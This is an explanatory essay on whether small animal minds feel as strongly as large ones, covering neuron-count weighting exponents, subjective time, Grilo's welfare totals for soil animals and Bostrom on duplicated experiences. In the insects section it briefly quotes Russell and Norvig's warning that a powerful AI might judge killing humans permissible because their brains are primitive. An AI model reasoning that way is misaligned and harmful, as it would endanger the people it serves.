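Tom Regan and Alasdair Cochrane defend equal moral status. Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that beings with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own have equal inherent value. His clearest examples were mammals at least a year old, so he wasn't making the claim for bees. He also accepted that death is a greater loss to a person than to a dog, and that people in an overloaded lifeboat may throw the dog overboard.

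Cochrane gives equal status to every sentient animal. He argues in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) that an individual either has interests or doesn't, so moral worth based on having interests can't come in degrees. Jorge Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, objects that this doesn't follow. He borrows Federico Zuolo's example that people either have money or don't, but some have more than others. Cochrane could reply that a threshold is sometimes all that matters, as when every adult gets one vote regardless of age. But he would then need a moral argument for ignoring differences above the threshold. Cochrane also doesn't claim that all animals feel equally strongly. He says the same interest can be stronger in one individual than in another, and he allows starving people to kill animals because he thinks people have the stronger interest in staying alive.

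The claim that small minds feel as strongly as large ones concerns the strength of feelings rather than their moral importance, and few authors defend it outright. Tomasik sets out the case at length on Reducing Suffering without endorsing it. He says the standard view among animal-rights philosophers gives a mouse's pain the same weight as the pain of a dog or a whale in similar distress. That view doesn't settle whether a mouse is ever in similar distress.

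### Signals on a creature's own scale

The main argument that small minds feel as strongly as large ones is that a signal matters to a creature only in comparison with its other signals. Tomasik has almost a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so stubbing his toe may activate more nervous tissue than a fatal electric shock does in the fly. But the stubbed toe is trivial to him, while the shock may be the most overwhelming thing the fly experiences.

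He develops the point with two characters. Harry, a human, is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee begins to hurt. Sam, a snail, is sexually aroused and moving towards an object when an experimenter gives him a shock.

| | "Ouch" messages | "I like this" messages | Ratio | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry at first | 500 | 500 | 1 to 1 | He is unsure whether to stop |
| Harry a minute later | 50 | 500 | 1 to 10 | He decides his knee no longer really hurts and carries on |
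| Sam | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | He recoils at once |

Harry's knee eventually sends the same number of pain signals as Sam's shock, yet Harry barely notices them, while Sam might call the shock one of his most painful experiences in recent memory. So we can't tell from the number of pain signals alone how much they matter to a creature.

It is less clear that Sam can suffer as much as Harry. Suppose Harry's knee sent 500 "ouch" messages and he got only 50 "I like this" messages. The ratio would be 10 to 1, as for Sam, and Harry would presumably stop just as quickly. Someone who weights by neurons would say that Harry hurts ten times as much as Sam, and someone who believes in equal strength would say that they hurt the same, but both would predict the same behaviour.

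The ratio of pain to pleasure also can't fully determine how strong a pain is. If the music stopped and Harry's "I like this" messages fell from 500 to 5, his ratio of pain to pleasure signals would be the same as Sam's. He might stop exercising, but the twinge in his knee would hardly become one of his worst pains of the year. A better version of the argument compares a pain with the worst pain the creature can feel. If a creature has *p* pain signals and can have at most *P*, the strength of its pain is *p*/*P*. With invented maximums of 50 for Sam and 50,000 for Harry, Sam's shock has a strength of 1 and Harry's twinge 0.001.

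By this measure, every creature's worst pain has a strength of 1. That equality is an assumption built into the formula, so a defender needs a reason to divide by *P*. Tomasik finds a possible reason in global workspace theory. If a signal becomes conscious by outcompeting other signals, its power depends on how strong those signals are, and the winning signal might dominate a small brain as completely as a large one.

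The researcher Carl Shulman objected that Harry could still make choices if all his pleasures and pains became ten times weaker. He would lose some fine distinctions, since his smallest pains might vanish, but the order of the rest would stay the same. But he might remember his earlier experiences and say they had been stronger and richer. Tomasik replied that Harry would still be comparing his feelings with his own starting point. If Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, he too would report that his old ones had been stronger.

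Tomasik's reply shows that Harry's memories don't put Harry above Sam. But if those memories are accurate, Shulman has shown that the worst pain Harry could feel before the change and the worst he could feel after it aren't equally bad, even though each is at the top of his scale at the time. If one person's scale can shrink, two creatures' scales can differ in size. Nobody remembers being both Harry and Sam, so nobody can compare them the way Harry compares his past and present.

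Behaviour doesn't reveal the absolute strength of a creature's feelings either. Multiplying the strength of all its feelings by the same positive number doesn't change which are stronger, so a creature that acts on those comparisons will make the same choices. The online discussion *might intense agony be widespread* includes the question of whether experiences could then have almost no intensity and still produce exactly the same behaviour. The argument from relative signals doesn't rule this out, though it seems odd.

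Measuring the strength of pain by the proportion of a creature's pain neurons that fire creates a further problem. If every pain neuron that stays silent during a toothache were removed, the proportion would rise to 100 per cent, although the remaining neurons would do exactly what they did before. It would be strange if this made the toothache worse. One could answer that the silent neurons affect the pain's strength because they could have fired, but then its strength would depend partly on events that never happen.

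Jason Schukraft, who reviewed differences in intensity across species for Rethink Priorities (2020), adds that the argument from relative signals works only if the strength of pain depends roughly on the proportion of pain neurons that are firing, and if small brains are more likely to have all of them firing at once. He found little evidence for either.

### Differences among people

Another argument for equality compares human beings with one another. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, and people differ greatly in intellectual ability. If larger or more complex brains felt more, we would expect men's pains to tend to be worse than women's and people with permanent intellectual disabilities to suffer less than other people, but hardly anyone believes either claim.

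Tomasik notes that a supporter of size weighting can accept human equality for practical reasons. People are similar enough that small differences aren't worth emphasising, and people have used claims of superiority to justify terrible harm. These are reasons to treat people as equals, but they don't explain why we also think that a man with a severe intellectual disability feels a broken leg as much as anyone else.

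The argument works better against intelligence as a measure of how strongly a mind feels than against neuron count, because healthy adults differ much more in ability than in brain size. Tomasik points out that people mock moths for flying at lamps, but a depressed person may also fail to work out which medicine would help her, though a superintelligent being might find the answer obvious. Her failure doesn't make her any less miserable.

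*might intense agony be widespread* applies similar reasoning to animals. If we met a human with a comparatively simple brain who reacted to injury as animals do, we would hesitate to say they felt only mild pain, so we should hesitate about animals too. The discussion also includes the objection that this argument applies to mammals at most. The objection is fair, because a person with an unusually simple brain would presumably still have many of the ordinary human mechanisms for pain, while a snail's nervous system differs from ours in far more than its simplicity.

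### Whether simpler minds might feel more

Some writers go further and suggest that simple minds may have stronger feelings than complex ones. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that an unintelligent animal might need sharper pain than a person would to learn the same lesson. Schukraft considers a similar argument that if pain is a teaching signal and slow learners need stronger signals, evolution might give them more intense pain. He calls this entirely speculative, since learning may depend more on how regularly an injury follows an action than on how much it hurts.

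Pain's role in learning can also suggest the opposite. An animal that lives for a few weeks has little time to use what it learns, so some researchers suspect that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain. They would still benefit from a warning when something was about to kill them, but perhaps not from feeling slightly ill after eating slightly bad food. The same reasoning might apply to larvae, most of which die before adulthood, although Schukraft mentions recent research suggesting, or perhaps assuming, that fruit fly larvae process harmful stimuli as adults do.

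Another argument is that pain is worse when no other thoughts lessen it. Schukraft quotes the philosopher Sahar Akhtar, who argues that an animal unable to remember being free of pain, or to expect the pain to end, can't think beyond its present state. It also can't tell itself that an injection is for its own good. James Yeates similarly suggests that animals better able to divide their attention feel less intense pain. Experiments on people modestly support this, since those who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli tend to be less sensitive to pain.

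But thinking about pain can also make it worse. People can become more sensitive to pain when they anticipate it anxiously, and they judge it as more severe when they think it is unfair. Akhtar suspects that animals with only a basic sense of time may be worst off, because they can dread pain but can't reason about when it will end. If she is right, suffering doesn't simply rise or fall with intelligence.

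Complex emotions might also cause worse suffering than physical pain can. Schukraft cites a 2011 study in which people with severe depression lost about 80 per cent of their wellbeing on average, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain or discomfort. An animal that can't be depressed may therefore never experience one of the worst human states. Yet parts of depression may not need a large brain. In one experiment, fruit flies subjected to days of uncontrollable shaking later consumed much less of a sweet reward than other flies. This might reflect a loss of pleasure or only a change in feeding.

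### Faster time in small animals

One reason to think small animals might fit more experience into each second is their higher flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Rethink Priorities used this measure to adjust its estimates. The rate is about 60 flashes a second for people, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. A killer fly can process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain. If experience speeds up in proportion to flicker perception, a minute of pain might feel to a bee like three to six minutes.

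Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, questions whether this would make the pain worse. He distinguishes how long a person thinks something lasted from how long it felt. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective time matters, the feeling of time passing must be what matters. Almost no published research on the psychology of time perception separates that feeling from judgments of duration.

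According to one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen accepts that this theory may explain such experiences, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because one's thoughts move faster during it. The theory is also hard to apply to bees, since nobody knows how to compare an amount of bee thought with an amount of human thought.

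On another theory, experience arrives in separate frames, like those of a film, and time feels longer when there are more of them. Mogensen objects to measuring suffering by counting frames of pain, because a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. Such a mind would have no number of frames, or infinitely many, or just one, and none of these would be a sensible measure of how much it suffered in a minute. More frames must therefore matter for some further reason, and he considers two.

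A mind with a faster frame rate might feel peaks of pain that a slower mind averages out. Suppose a pain has an intensity of 2 half the time and 8 the other half, and its badness at each moment is the square of the intensity felt. A mind that feels both levels has an average badness of (4 + 64) / 2 = 34, which is 36 per cent worse than the 25 for a mind that feels only the average intensity of 5. But frame rate makes no difference if the pain is steady, and it is a guess that slower minds feel the average.

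Alternatively, there might be unnoticed gaps between frames. If each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, packing the moments closer together can multiply the total time in pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With moments of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 40, the total could at most triple. If the moments become shorter as they become more frequent, the total might not rise at all. On this account, the pain is worse because it fills more time on the clock, not because it feels longer.

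Mogensen also discusses a thought experiment that persuades many people that clock time doesn't matter to how well someone fares. Researchers record all of Simone's neural activity throughout her life and later simulate it on a computer, once in under an hour and once over several decades. If the simulations are conscious, they have the same experiences, and neither copy could tell the difference. That doesn't prove they fare equally well, because in one sense a person in pain for six minutes also can't tell her situation from one minute of pain with false memories of the previous five. Even if the copies did fare equally well, Mogensen thinks that perhaps neither felt time nor clock time fundamentally matters. If felt time does matter, it makes a bee's pain longer but not more intense.

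### What evolution makes likely

Schukraft uses evolution to argue against two extremes. He rejects the animal advocate Matt Ball's suggestion that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling", because pain that barely registered would do little to make an animal protect itself. He also doubts that any animal has only extremely intense feelings, because overwhelming pain would distract the animal and make it worse at choosing what to do.

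Someone who thinks insects have only faint feelings could reply that faint feelings are enough to motivate an insect if they compete only with other faint feelings. Schukraft answers that intensity and motivation normally go together, so this person must either deny that insects are motivated or explain how evolution separated the two. That puts too much of the burden of proof on this person. Although people usually try harder to escape their stronger pains, we don't know whether two species with equally strong motives have equally strong pains, which is the point in dispute.

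His conclusion about mammals has better support. The brain regions and chemicals involved in emotion are similar in people and other mammals, and certain fast brain rhythms vary with pain in people, mice and rats. Rethink Priorities therefore thinks that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity. Since a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, this is evidence against intensity being strictly proportional to neuron count. It doesn't establish that the ranges are equal, because a rhythm that rises with pain within each species doesn't show how one species' pain compares with another's. The evidence is even weaker for bees, whose brains are much less like ours.

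Intensity might also vary for reasons unrelated to brain size. Predators look for injured prey, so evolution may have favoured prey that feel less pain, or prey that only hide it better. Some researchers think highly social animals feel worse pain because showing distress brings help. Two species could also be capable of equally intense pain but differ in how often they feel it. In Schukraft's imaginary example, pigs and chickens can both feel pain as bad as −100, but pigs' experiences commonly range between −90 and +90 and chickens' between −10 and +10.

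### The branch predictor

If feelings are relative to a creature's own scale, even a very simple system could feel intense pain, which is a strange consequence. Tomasik quotes a secondhand report of the researcher Daniel Dewey's argument that each state of a simpler mind is a larger share of all the states it can be in, so a system with only two states, pain and not-pain, would experience "cosmic amounts of pain". A person's pain, by contrast, is only part of what her brain is doing.

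Tomasik's real example is a branch predictor, a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which instructions will come next so that the processor can start on them early. We can describe it as a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, so a wrong guess is the worst outcome on its scale. If reaching that outcome were enough for maximal suffering, a wrong guess would be as bad as a zebra's pain as a predator tears it apart.

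The result also depends on how we describe the circuit. Tomasik mentions that we could instead describe its goal as minimising delay. The worst outcome would then be an infinite delay, which is much rarer, and an ordinary wrong guess would be near the mild end of the scale. Nothing in the circuit seems to make one description correct. An animal's scale may be less arbitrary, since its pains affect many kinds of behaviour, but someone who measures feelings by goals and failures still has to say what determines the scale.

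A defender of equal strength can reply that branch predictors feel nothing, and that the claim covers only beings that feel. This is a good reply for someone who thinks there is a sharp boundary between feeling and not feeling. Tomasik thinks we decide what to call conscious, so his version of the reply would be to set a minimum level of complexity and treat every mind above it equally. A tiny difference at the boundary would then make an enormous difference to how much a creature counts. If the minimum were 100,000 neurons, adding one neuron to an insect with 99,999 would take it from counting for nothing to counting as much as a person. Tomasik prefers a weight that rises continuously.

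Even if strength of feeling rises continuously with the size of a mind, some small minds could feel almost as strongly as large ones. Tomasik quotes a guess that the capacity for suffering rises with the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, but may level off well before it reaches fish or even insects. A similar formula based on neurons could set a mind's strength of feeling at *n* / (*n* + 10,000), where *n* is its number of neurons. A system with ten neurons would score 0.001, a worm with 300 would score 0.03, a bee would score 0.99 and a person almost exactly 1. This formula needs neither the suffering circuit nor the sudden jump. But the 10,000 is invented, so the formula shows only that near-equality is coherent. Replacing 10,000 with 100 million would reduce the bee's score to about 0.009.

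### Insects and the burden of caring

In his 2008 article, DeGrazia objects that equality would be too demanding if insects turned out to be sentient. If all sentient beings had equal status, it would be urgent to find out whether insects feel, because if they do, we routinely harm trillions of beings that matter as much as we do. Most people don't think the question is urgent, and DeGrazia takes this as a sign that insects would have lower status even if they were sentient.

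Tomasik replies that people have a strong interest in ignoring small brains because life would be much harder if they didn't. That makes the common reaction suspect, although he admits the reaction also shows that many people really do care less about insects. He quotes a warning by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that a powerful AI might reason the same way and conclude that it is permissible to kill humans because our brains are primitive compared with its own.

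The burden of avoiding harm to insects may be relevant to what we owe them. Valadez raises a similar objection against Cochrane, arguing that equal status would make it wrong to spend far more on human medicine than on treating frogs and squirrels. He grants that difficulty isn't a decisive reason to reject an obligation, but thinks there are limits to what anyone can reasonably ask of us. Such limits might mean that nobody has a duty to avoid every insect underfoot, but they don't make it less likely that an insect's pain is as strong as ours.

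## How the sums come out for many small minds and one large one

Many small minds often count for more in total than one large one, even if feeling comes in degrees. If every mind that feels counts equally, the small minds count for more because there are more of them. If larger minds get more weight, the large one can count for far more than any of the small ones and still count for less than all of them together.

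### Dividing a stock of neurons

Suppose we have *B* neurons and can make them into *N* minds of equal size, so each mind has *n* = *B*/*N* neurons and a weight of *n*^α, where α is the size exponent. Suppose too that every mind fares equally well on its own scale, at a level we can call 1, and that we can add up welfare as the total view does. Then

total = N × n^α = (B/n) × n^α = B × n^(α−1)

One mind made from all the neurons would have a total of B^α. Dividing the total for the many by the total for the one gives

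N × (B/N)^α ÷ B^α = N^(1−α)

So *N* small minds are worth N^(1−α) times as much as one large mind made from the same neurons. For example, 86 billion neurons could make one human-sized mind or 86,000 minds that each have a million neurons, slightly more than a bee has.

| Size exponent α | Weight of one small mind, if the large mind has 1 | Value of all 86,000 small minds, if the large mind has 1 |
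|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 86,000 |
| 0.4 | 1/94 | 913 |
| 1 | 1/86,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/7.4 billion | 1/86,000 |

The exponent of 0.4 is Tomasik's. A cockroach has about a million neurons, so the result of 913 mostly follows from his intuition that a cockroach matters about a hundredth as much as a person. At that weight, 86,000 cockroaches are worth roughly 900 people. He meant the hundredth as a minimum, so 0.4 is an upper limit for α. If a person mattered only ten times as much as a cockroach, α would be 0.2 and the small minds together would be worth about 8,900 times as much as the large one.

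The right exponent may also depend on whether we are creating a mind or hurting one. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik pictures a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face makes another 100,000 suffer, so it adds 1,000,000^(5/6) units of insect suffering. The person's ordinary existence, however, contains a million times as much suffering as an insect's. So he thinks weight rises more nearly in proportion to brain size when the choice is whether an animal exists. We face that choice here, but he doesn't specify whether his cockroach comparison concerns creating animals or hurting them. At α = 5/6, the small minds would be worth only 6.6 times as much as the large one.

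Tomasik calls this example contrived, and the exponent of 5/6 is less general than it looks. If a punch always added suffering in a tenth of a brain's parts, the harm would be proportional to brain size among large brains, and the 5/6 would come only from comparing a large brain with a single insect's. The example also assumes that parts of a brain can suffer.

Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a telecommunications network is proportional to the square of its number of users. An online commenter whom Tomasik cites suggested that something similar might be true of brains, which would make α equal to 2. If any neuron could connect to any neuron, including itself, *n* neurons would have *n*² possible connections. But a human neuron has only about 7,000 connections on average, and Tomasik points out that a brain with every neuron connected equally to every other couldn't carry information. If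 neurons in small brains also had about 7,000 connections each, total connections would be proportional to the number of neurons, and α would be 1 again.

### Weight per neuron

Even if larger minds feel more, therefore, the large mind does not necessarily come out ahead. At α = 0.4 it has 94 times the weight of a small one but uses 86,000 times as many neurons. It comes out ahead only if weight rises faster than size. At α = 0.9, close to strict proportion, the small minds together are worth about three times as much as the large one, and at α = 1.1 they are worth about a third as much.

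The same test, dividing a mind's weight by its number of neurons to see which size gives the most, also works for formulas that aren't powers of *n*. The levelling-off formula in the previous section, *n*/(*n* + 10,000), gives 1/(*n* + 10,000) per neuron, which is always higher for smaller minds. But making minds smaller adds almost nothing once they have far fewer than 10,000 neurons, because their weight is then almost proportional to their number of neurons. However 86 billion neurons are divided, the small minds together can't be worth more than 8.6 million times as much as the one large mind.

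*On moral scaling laws*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, considers several ways weight might rise with complexity. Weight would be proportional to size if many small parts of a brain each produced some feeling independently. It would rise faster if feeling came from interactions between different kinds of parts. With two kinds, doubling the number of each would quadruple the possible pairs, so the exponent α would be 2, and with three kinds it would be 3. The essay adds that many possible interactions in a large brain may never affect anything, which would lower the exponent, perhaps below 1.

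If the exponent α stays above 1 at every size, the best use of resources is a single mind as large as possible. The essay describes one made from nearly all the matter within reach and kept in a slightly pleasant state, even if galaxy-sized minds could be much happier. With a high α, adding up welfare can therefore favour one huge, barely happy mind, rather than the huge numbers of barely happy creatures that philosophers often worry it favours.

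### The smallest mind that feels

When α is below 1, dividing the same neurons among smaller minds raises the total value. At α = 0.4, the formula gives 86 billion single-neuron minds a total value over three million times that of one person. Hardly anyone believes that a single neuron feels anything, so the formula needs a minimum size, *m*, below which a mind has no weight. The best size is then exactly *m*, and the best total is (B/m)^(1−α) times the value of the large mind.

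| Smallest mind that feels | Value at α = 0 | Value at α = 0.4 | Value at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 neurons | 86,000 | 913 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 neurons | 860,000 | 3,600 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 neurons | 8.6 million | 14,500 | 4.9 |
| 300 neurons | 287 million | 119,000 | 7.0 |

So anyone who thinks α is below 1 needs to know where feeling begins before deciding what to create. Someone sure that α is above 1 can ignore that question, as long as the large mind feels something.

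A designed mind might be sentient with fewer neurons than the smallest sentient animal has. Animals use many of their neurons to run their bodies, and a designer could leave those out.

If the boundary of sentience is vague, *m* has no exact value. Suppose minds with 300 neurons definitely feel nothing, minds with a million definitely feel something, and there is no fact about whether minds of some sizes in between feel anything. Then there is no fact about which size is best or exactly how much welfare the best division would produce. To be safe, we could make the smallest minds that definitely feel. But "definitely feels" probably has borderline cases too, and this rule might rule out slightly smaller minds that aren't definitely worse.

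The table also assumes that a mind has its full weight as soon as it reaches the minimum size. If feeling starts very faint, as on Godfrey-Smith's escalator, a mind at the boundary should have almost no weight. One way to represent this is to replace *n*^α with (*n* − *m*)^α. The most weight per neuron then comes at

n = m/(1 − α)

At α = 0.4 the best mind is about 1.7 times the minimum size, and at α = 0.9 it is ten times the minimum. So if feeling starts out faint, the best minds are larger, but their size still depends on the minimum size at which feeling begins.

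### Small minds that fare worse

So far we have assumed that every mind fares equally well on its own scale. If each small mind has a welfare of *u* on its own scale and the large mind has *U*, the small minds together are worth (*u*/*U*) × N^(1−α) times as much as the large one. In the example with 86,000 minds, the small minds are worth more at α = 0.4 if each fares more than 1/913 as well as the large mind. At α = 0.9, each has to fare about a third as well. Small minds may have few ways to enjoy themselves, but at a low α that would be unlikely to change which side is worth more.

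If the small minds' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, their total welfare is negative, and a lower exponent makes it more negative. Suppose the large mind's welfare is 0.5 and each small mind's is −0.1. At α = 0.4, the small minds together contain about 183 times as much net suffering as the large mind contains net happiness. Giving small minds a lot of weight is therefore a reason to create them only if their lives would be good.

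### Energy, computation and money

Neurons are rarely the scarce resource, so suppose instead that the budget is fixed and that keeping a mind of *n* neurons alive costs an amount proportional to *n*^β. The budget then pays for a number of minds proportional to *n*^(−β). If each mind's weight is proportional to *n*^α, their total weight is proportional to *n*^(α−β). Smaller minds therefore give a greater total weight if α is below β. The cut-off for α is 1 only when costs are proportional to the number of neurons.

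For the energy that brains use, it may be close to 1. A study by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A comment on Vasco Grilo's online post *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (2025) quotes the study.

But animals also need energy for their bodies. In *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations* (2026), Grilo puts resting energy use, adjusted to 25 °C, at 82.8 watts for a person and 1.17 watts for a brown rat, so the energy for one person would support about 71 rats. If a rat has 200 million neurons, the figure he uses for wild mammals, a person has 430 times as many. The 71 rats then have more weight than the person only if the exponent α is below about 0.70. The same calculation puts the cut-off at 0.89 for shrimps and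 1.25 for nematodes (tiny worms). An exponent of 0.8 would therefore favour a person over rats but shrimps over a person.

Fixed costs also favour larger minds. If every mind needs a container or body that costs as much as *f* neurons, regardless of the mind's size, the best size is *αf*/(1 − *α*) neurons, provided minds of that size can feel. With a fixed cost equal to that of a million neurons and *α* = 0.4, the best mind would have about 670,000 neurons, even if much smaller minds could feel.

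In the choice between beef and chicken, the cut-off moves to an exponent of about 1.9. *On moral scaling laws* suggests that we might need to reconsider the argument for eating beef instead of chicken if weight rises faster than brain size. On Scott Alexander's figures, one cow provides as many calories as 135 chickens, and on Grilo's figures, a cow has about 14 times as many neurons as a chicken. At α = 1, a cow has the weight of only 14 chickens, so beef does less harm if we count only deaths. At α = 2, a cow has the weight of 184 chickens, so chicken does less harm.

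It is less clear what *n* should be for computation. Tomasik imagines two brains that do the same things, one of which uses far less efficient algorithms. He doesn't think the inefficient one should count more in direct proportion to its extra steps. If the two feel the same, a fixed amount of computation produces more welfare when it runs the efficient one, whichever size of mind is best. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* allows that digital minds might produce enormous value either because they are cheap to make in large numbers or because a single one could benefit far more than any human.

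O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls the rate at which a species turns resources into welfare its "efficiency of welfare production". He argues that someone who wants to maximize total welfare and thinks only pleasure and pain matter should create as many members of the most efficient species as possible. He uses mice as an example but doesn't claim that they are the most efficient species. He says humans might be, if activities such as listening to excellent music and doing intellectual work have extra value.

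Money can also help animals that already exist. In *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way* (2025), Grilo compares campaigns to free hens from cages with a programme for killing farmed shrimps more humanely. If we count only the hens and shrimps, the shrimp programme is about 29 times as cost-effective at α = 0.5 by his figures, and the two are roughly equal at α = 1. If we rescale his figures to α = 0.19, the shrimp programme is over 300 times as cost-effective.

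### Grilo's estimates for very small animals

Grilo has applied the formula to the world's animals. For each group, he multiplies the number alive by the welfare range of one animal and by how well he thinks it fares on its own scale. He sets the welfare range at (*n*/86 billion)^α, so a person has a range of 1. The table shows each group's total divided by the total for all humans. The results for α = 1 follow from his figures for neuron counts and how well the animals fare.

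| Animals | Number alive | Neurons each | α = 0.19 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion | 86,000 | −20 | −0.28 | −0.0003 |
| Wild fish | 10^15 | 10 million | −6,240 | −377 | −4 |
| Soil ants | 5 × 10^16 | 250,000 | −155,000 | −2,980 | −5 |
| Soil mites | 6 × 10^18 | 2,750 | −8.3 million | −39,500 | −7 |
| Soil nematodes | 5 × 10^20 | 240 | −405 million | −902,000 | −48 |

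The total for nematodes falls by a factor of more than eight million between α = 0.19 and α = 1. At α = 1.5, it would be about a four-hundredth of the human total. The soil animals in this comparison together have the largest total, positive or negative, at exponents up to 1.24, and humans do from 1.25. The change comes above 1 because soil nematodes have about 169 times as many neurons in total as humans do.

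The totals are negative because Grilo assumes these animals have bad lives. For all of them except farmed shrimps, he sets welfare at −0.25 on a scale where 1 is a fully happy life. He calls this a speculative guess and says he could easily imagine nematodes having good lives. Changing the sign would make the totals positive without changing their size.

The exponent of 0.19 has some support, but less than its precision suggests. Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the welfare ranges in Rethink Priorities' book. In the example with 86,000 minds, this exponent would make the small minds together worth about 10,200 times as much as the large one. But it only summarises the book's estimates, so it can't be more reliable than they are. Those estimates also stop at shrimps, which have about 360 times as many neurons as Grilo's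 nematodes. In 2025, Grilo himself preferred an exponent of 0.5.

A commenter on Grilo's 2025 post objected that about 300 neurons are too few for any welfare. Grilo replied that welfare might well fall much faster at very small sizes, but he was too uncertain to assume a cut-off. He thinks nematodes have at least a 10 per cent chance of being sentient. He quotes a review reporting that the worm *C. elegans* learns by association and reacts more slowly to heat when given morphine. These findings make nematode sentience harder to dismiss, but don't establish it.

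He also tested a cut-off by giving no weight to any animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp. This removes nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny insect-like animals) but keeps ants and termites. At α = 0.5, the soil total falls from about 977,000 to about 6,750 times the human total, so soil animals still dominate. But termites have only 1.16 times as many neurons as shrimps, and ants 2.91 times. A cut-off at 300,000 neurons would remove both and reduce the soil total to zero.

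A cut-off can change whether an action seems to do good or harm. Grilo estimates that cage-free campaigns increase the use of farmland, which reduces the number of soil animals. He assumes that soil animals are better off not existing, so at α = 0.19 the benefit to them is 77,800 times the benefit to the hens. When he counts only ants and termites, the effect on soil animals becomes a harm 20 times as large as the benefit to the hens, because he expects the change in land use to increase the number of termites. These figures depend partly on a guess by Google's Gemini chatbot about which habitats the farmland would replace, so they are weak evidence about cage-free campaigns themselves.

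Grilo's 2026 post replaces neurons with resting energy use, which lets him include trees and microbes. Soil nematodes together use only about 1.2 times as much energy as all humans, so comparing the two groups is much like comparing two ways of dividing one stock of resources. The nematode total is −77,800 times the human total when the exponent α is 0.5, −0.35 times at α = 1 and about −0.0000016 times at α = 1.5. For soil bacteria and archaea (both single-celled microbes), the figures are −64 billion, −389 and about −0.0000024. Microbes have the largest total at exponents up to 1.06, and trees do from 1.07.

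The figures for trees and microbes are the least credible. One commenter objected that energy use may be related to welfare only because animals with more neurons use more energy, in which case the formula shouldn't apply to organisms without neurons. Grilo conceded this might be right. For shrimps, his preferred exponent in 2025 gave a thousandth of a person's welfare range, but in the 2026 post he wrote that a millionth could be a much better estimate than the roughly one fifth some charity evaluators use.

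## Whether a large mind contains many or can be divided into them

The calculations so far count a human brain as one mind. That count is wrong if a human brain already contains thousands of beings that feel, because making one large mind would also make many smaller ones. Dividing the brain might then add very little. But if the brain contains only one being that feels, dividing it could turn one sufferer into many without using any more material.

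### Two brains in the same pain

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers two brains that match atom for atom and are in the same conscious state. He asks whether there are two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or one experience with two physical bases, which he calls Unification. This is a separate question from whether there are two people, since two people might share one experience, or one person might have two identical ones.

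Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, chance will almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, nothing we did could then add any pain or pleasure. (An infinite universe is awkward for Duplication too, since one more pain doesn't increase an infinite total, but at least the pain we cause would be an extra one.)

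His second argument is that Unification would undermine the evidence we get from measurements. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some observers will get a faulty reading of 3.1. If the true figure is 2.7, readings of 2.7 are far more common, which is why ours is good evidence. But on Unification each possible experience occurs only once, so faulty readings would be about as common as accurate ones, and our own reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

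The only author Bostrom found who disagreed was Arnold Zuboff, who thinks that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching pieces one at a time until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of these brains, no single swap seems to move you across the table, yet you finish at the other end. Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is at most a puzzle about where you are, because at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, whichever one we call yours.

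Unification has a better defence than Zuboff's. Its supporters could count the people in pain instead of the pains, and say that copying the brain is wrong because a second person then suffers the same pain. They could also count observers instead of observations, which would make our temperature reading good evidence again. Zuboff can't use this defence because he believes there is only one person. Those who use it would still have to accept that your brain shares its experiences with any matching brain in a distant galaxy, which is hard to believe. Duplication is simpler, and most of what follows assumes it.

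### Splitting a computer down the middle

If copying a brain adds an experience, the new experience must begin at some point. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines one made of copper wires, which runs a simulated mind and its surroundings, and turns it into two:

1. Current flows along the wires as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire, which no current happens to cross.
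3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. We pull the two halves apart and adjust the power so that each has the original current and voltage.

Imagining a plane through the wires changes nothing, and the halves are already working separately before we pull them apart, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. The current flows as before, but the insulation changes what would happen in other circumstances. Each half would now respond separately to its own inputs, whereas before, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current through the lower half. Bostrom concludes that such facts about what would happen help to determine how many minds there are.

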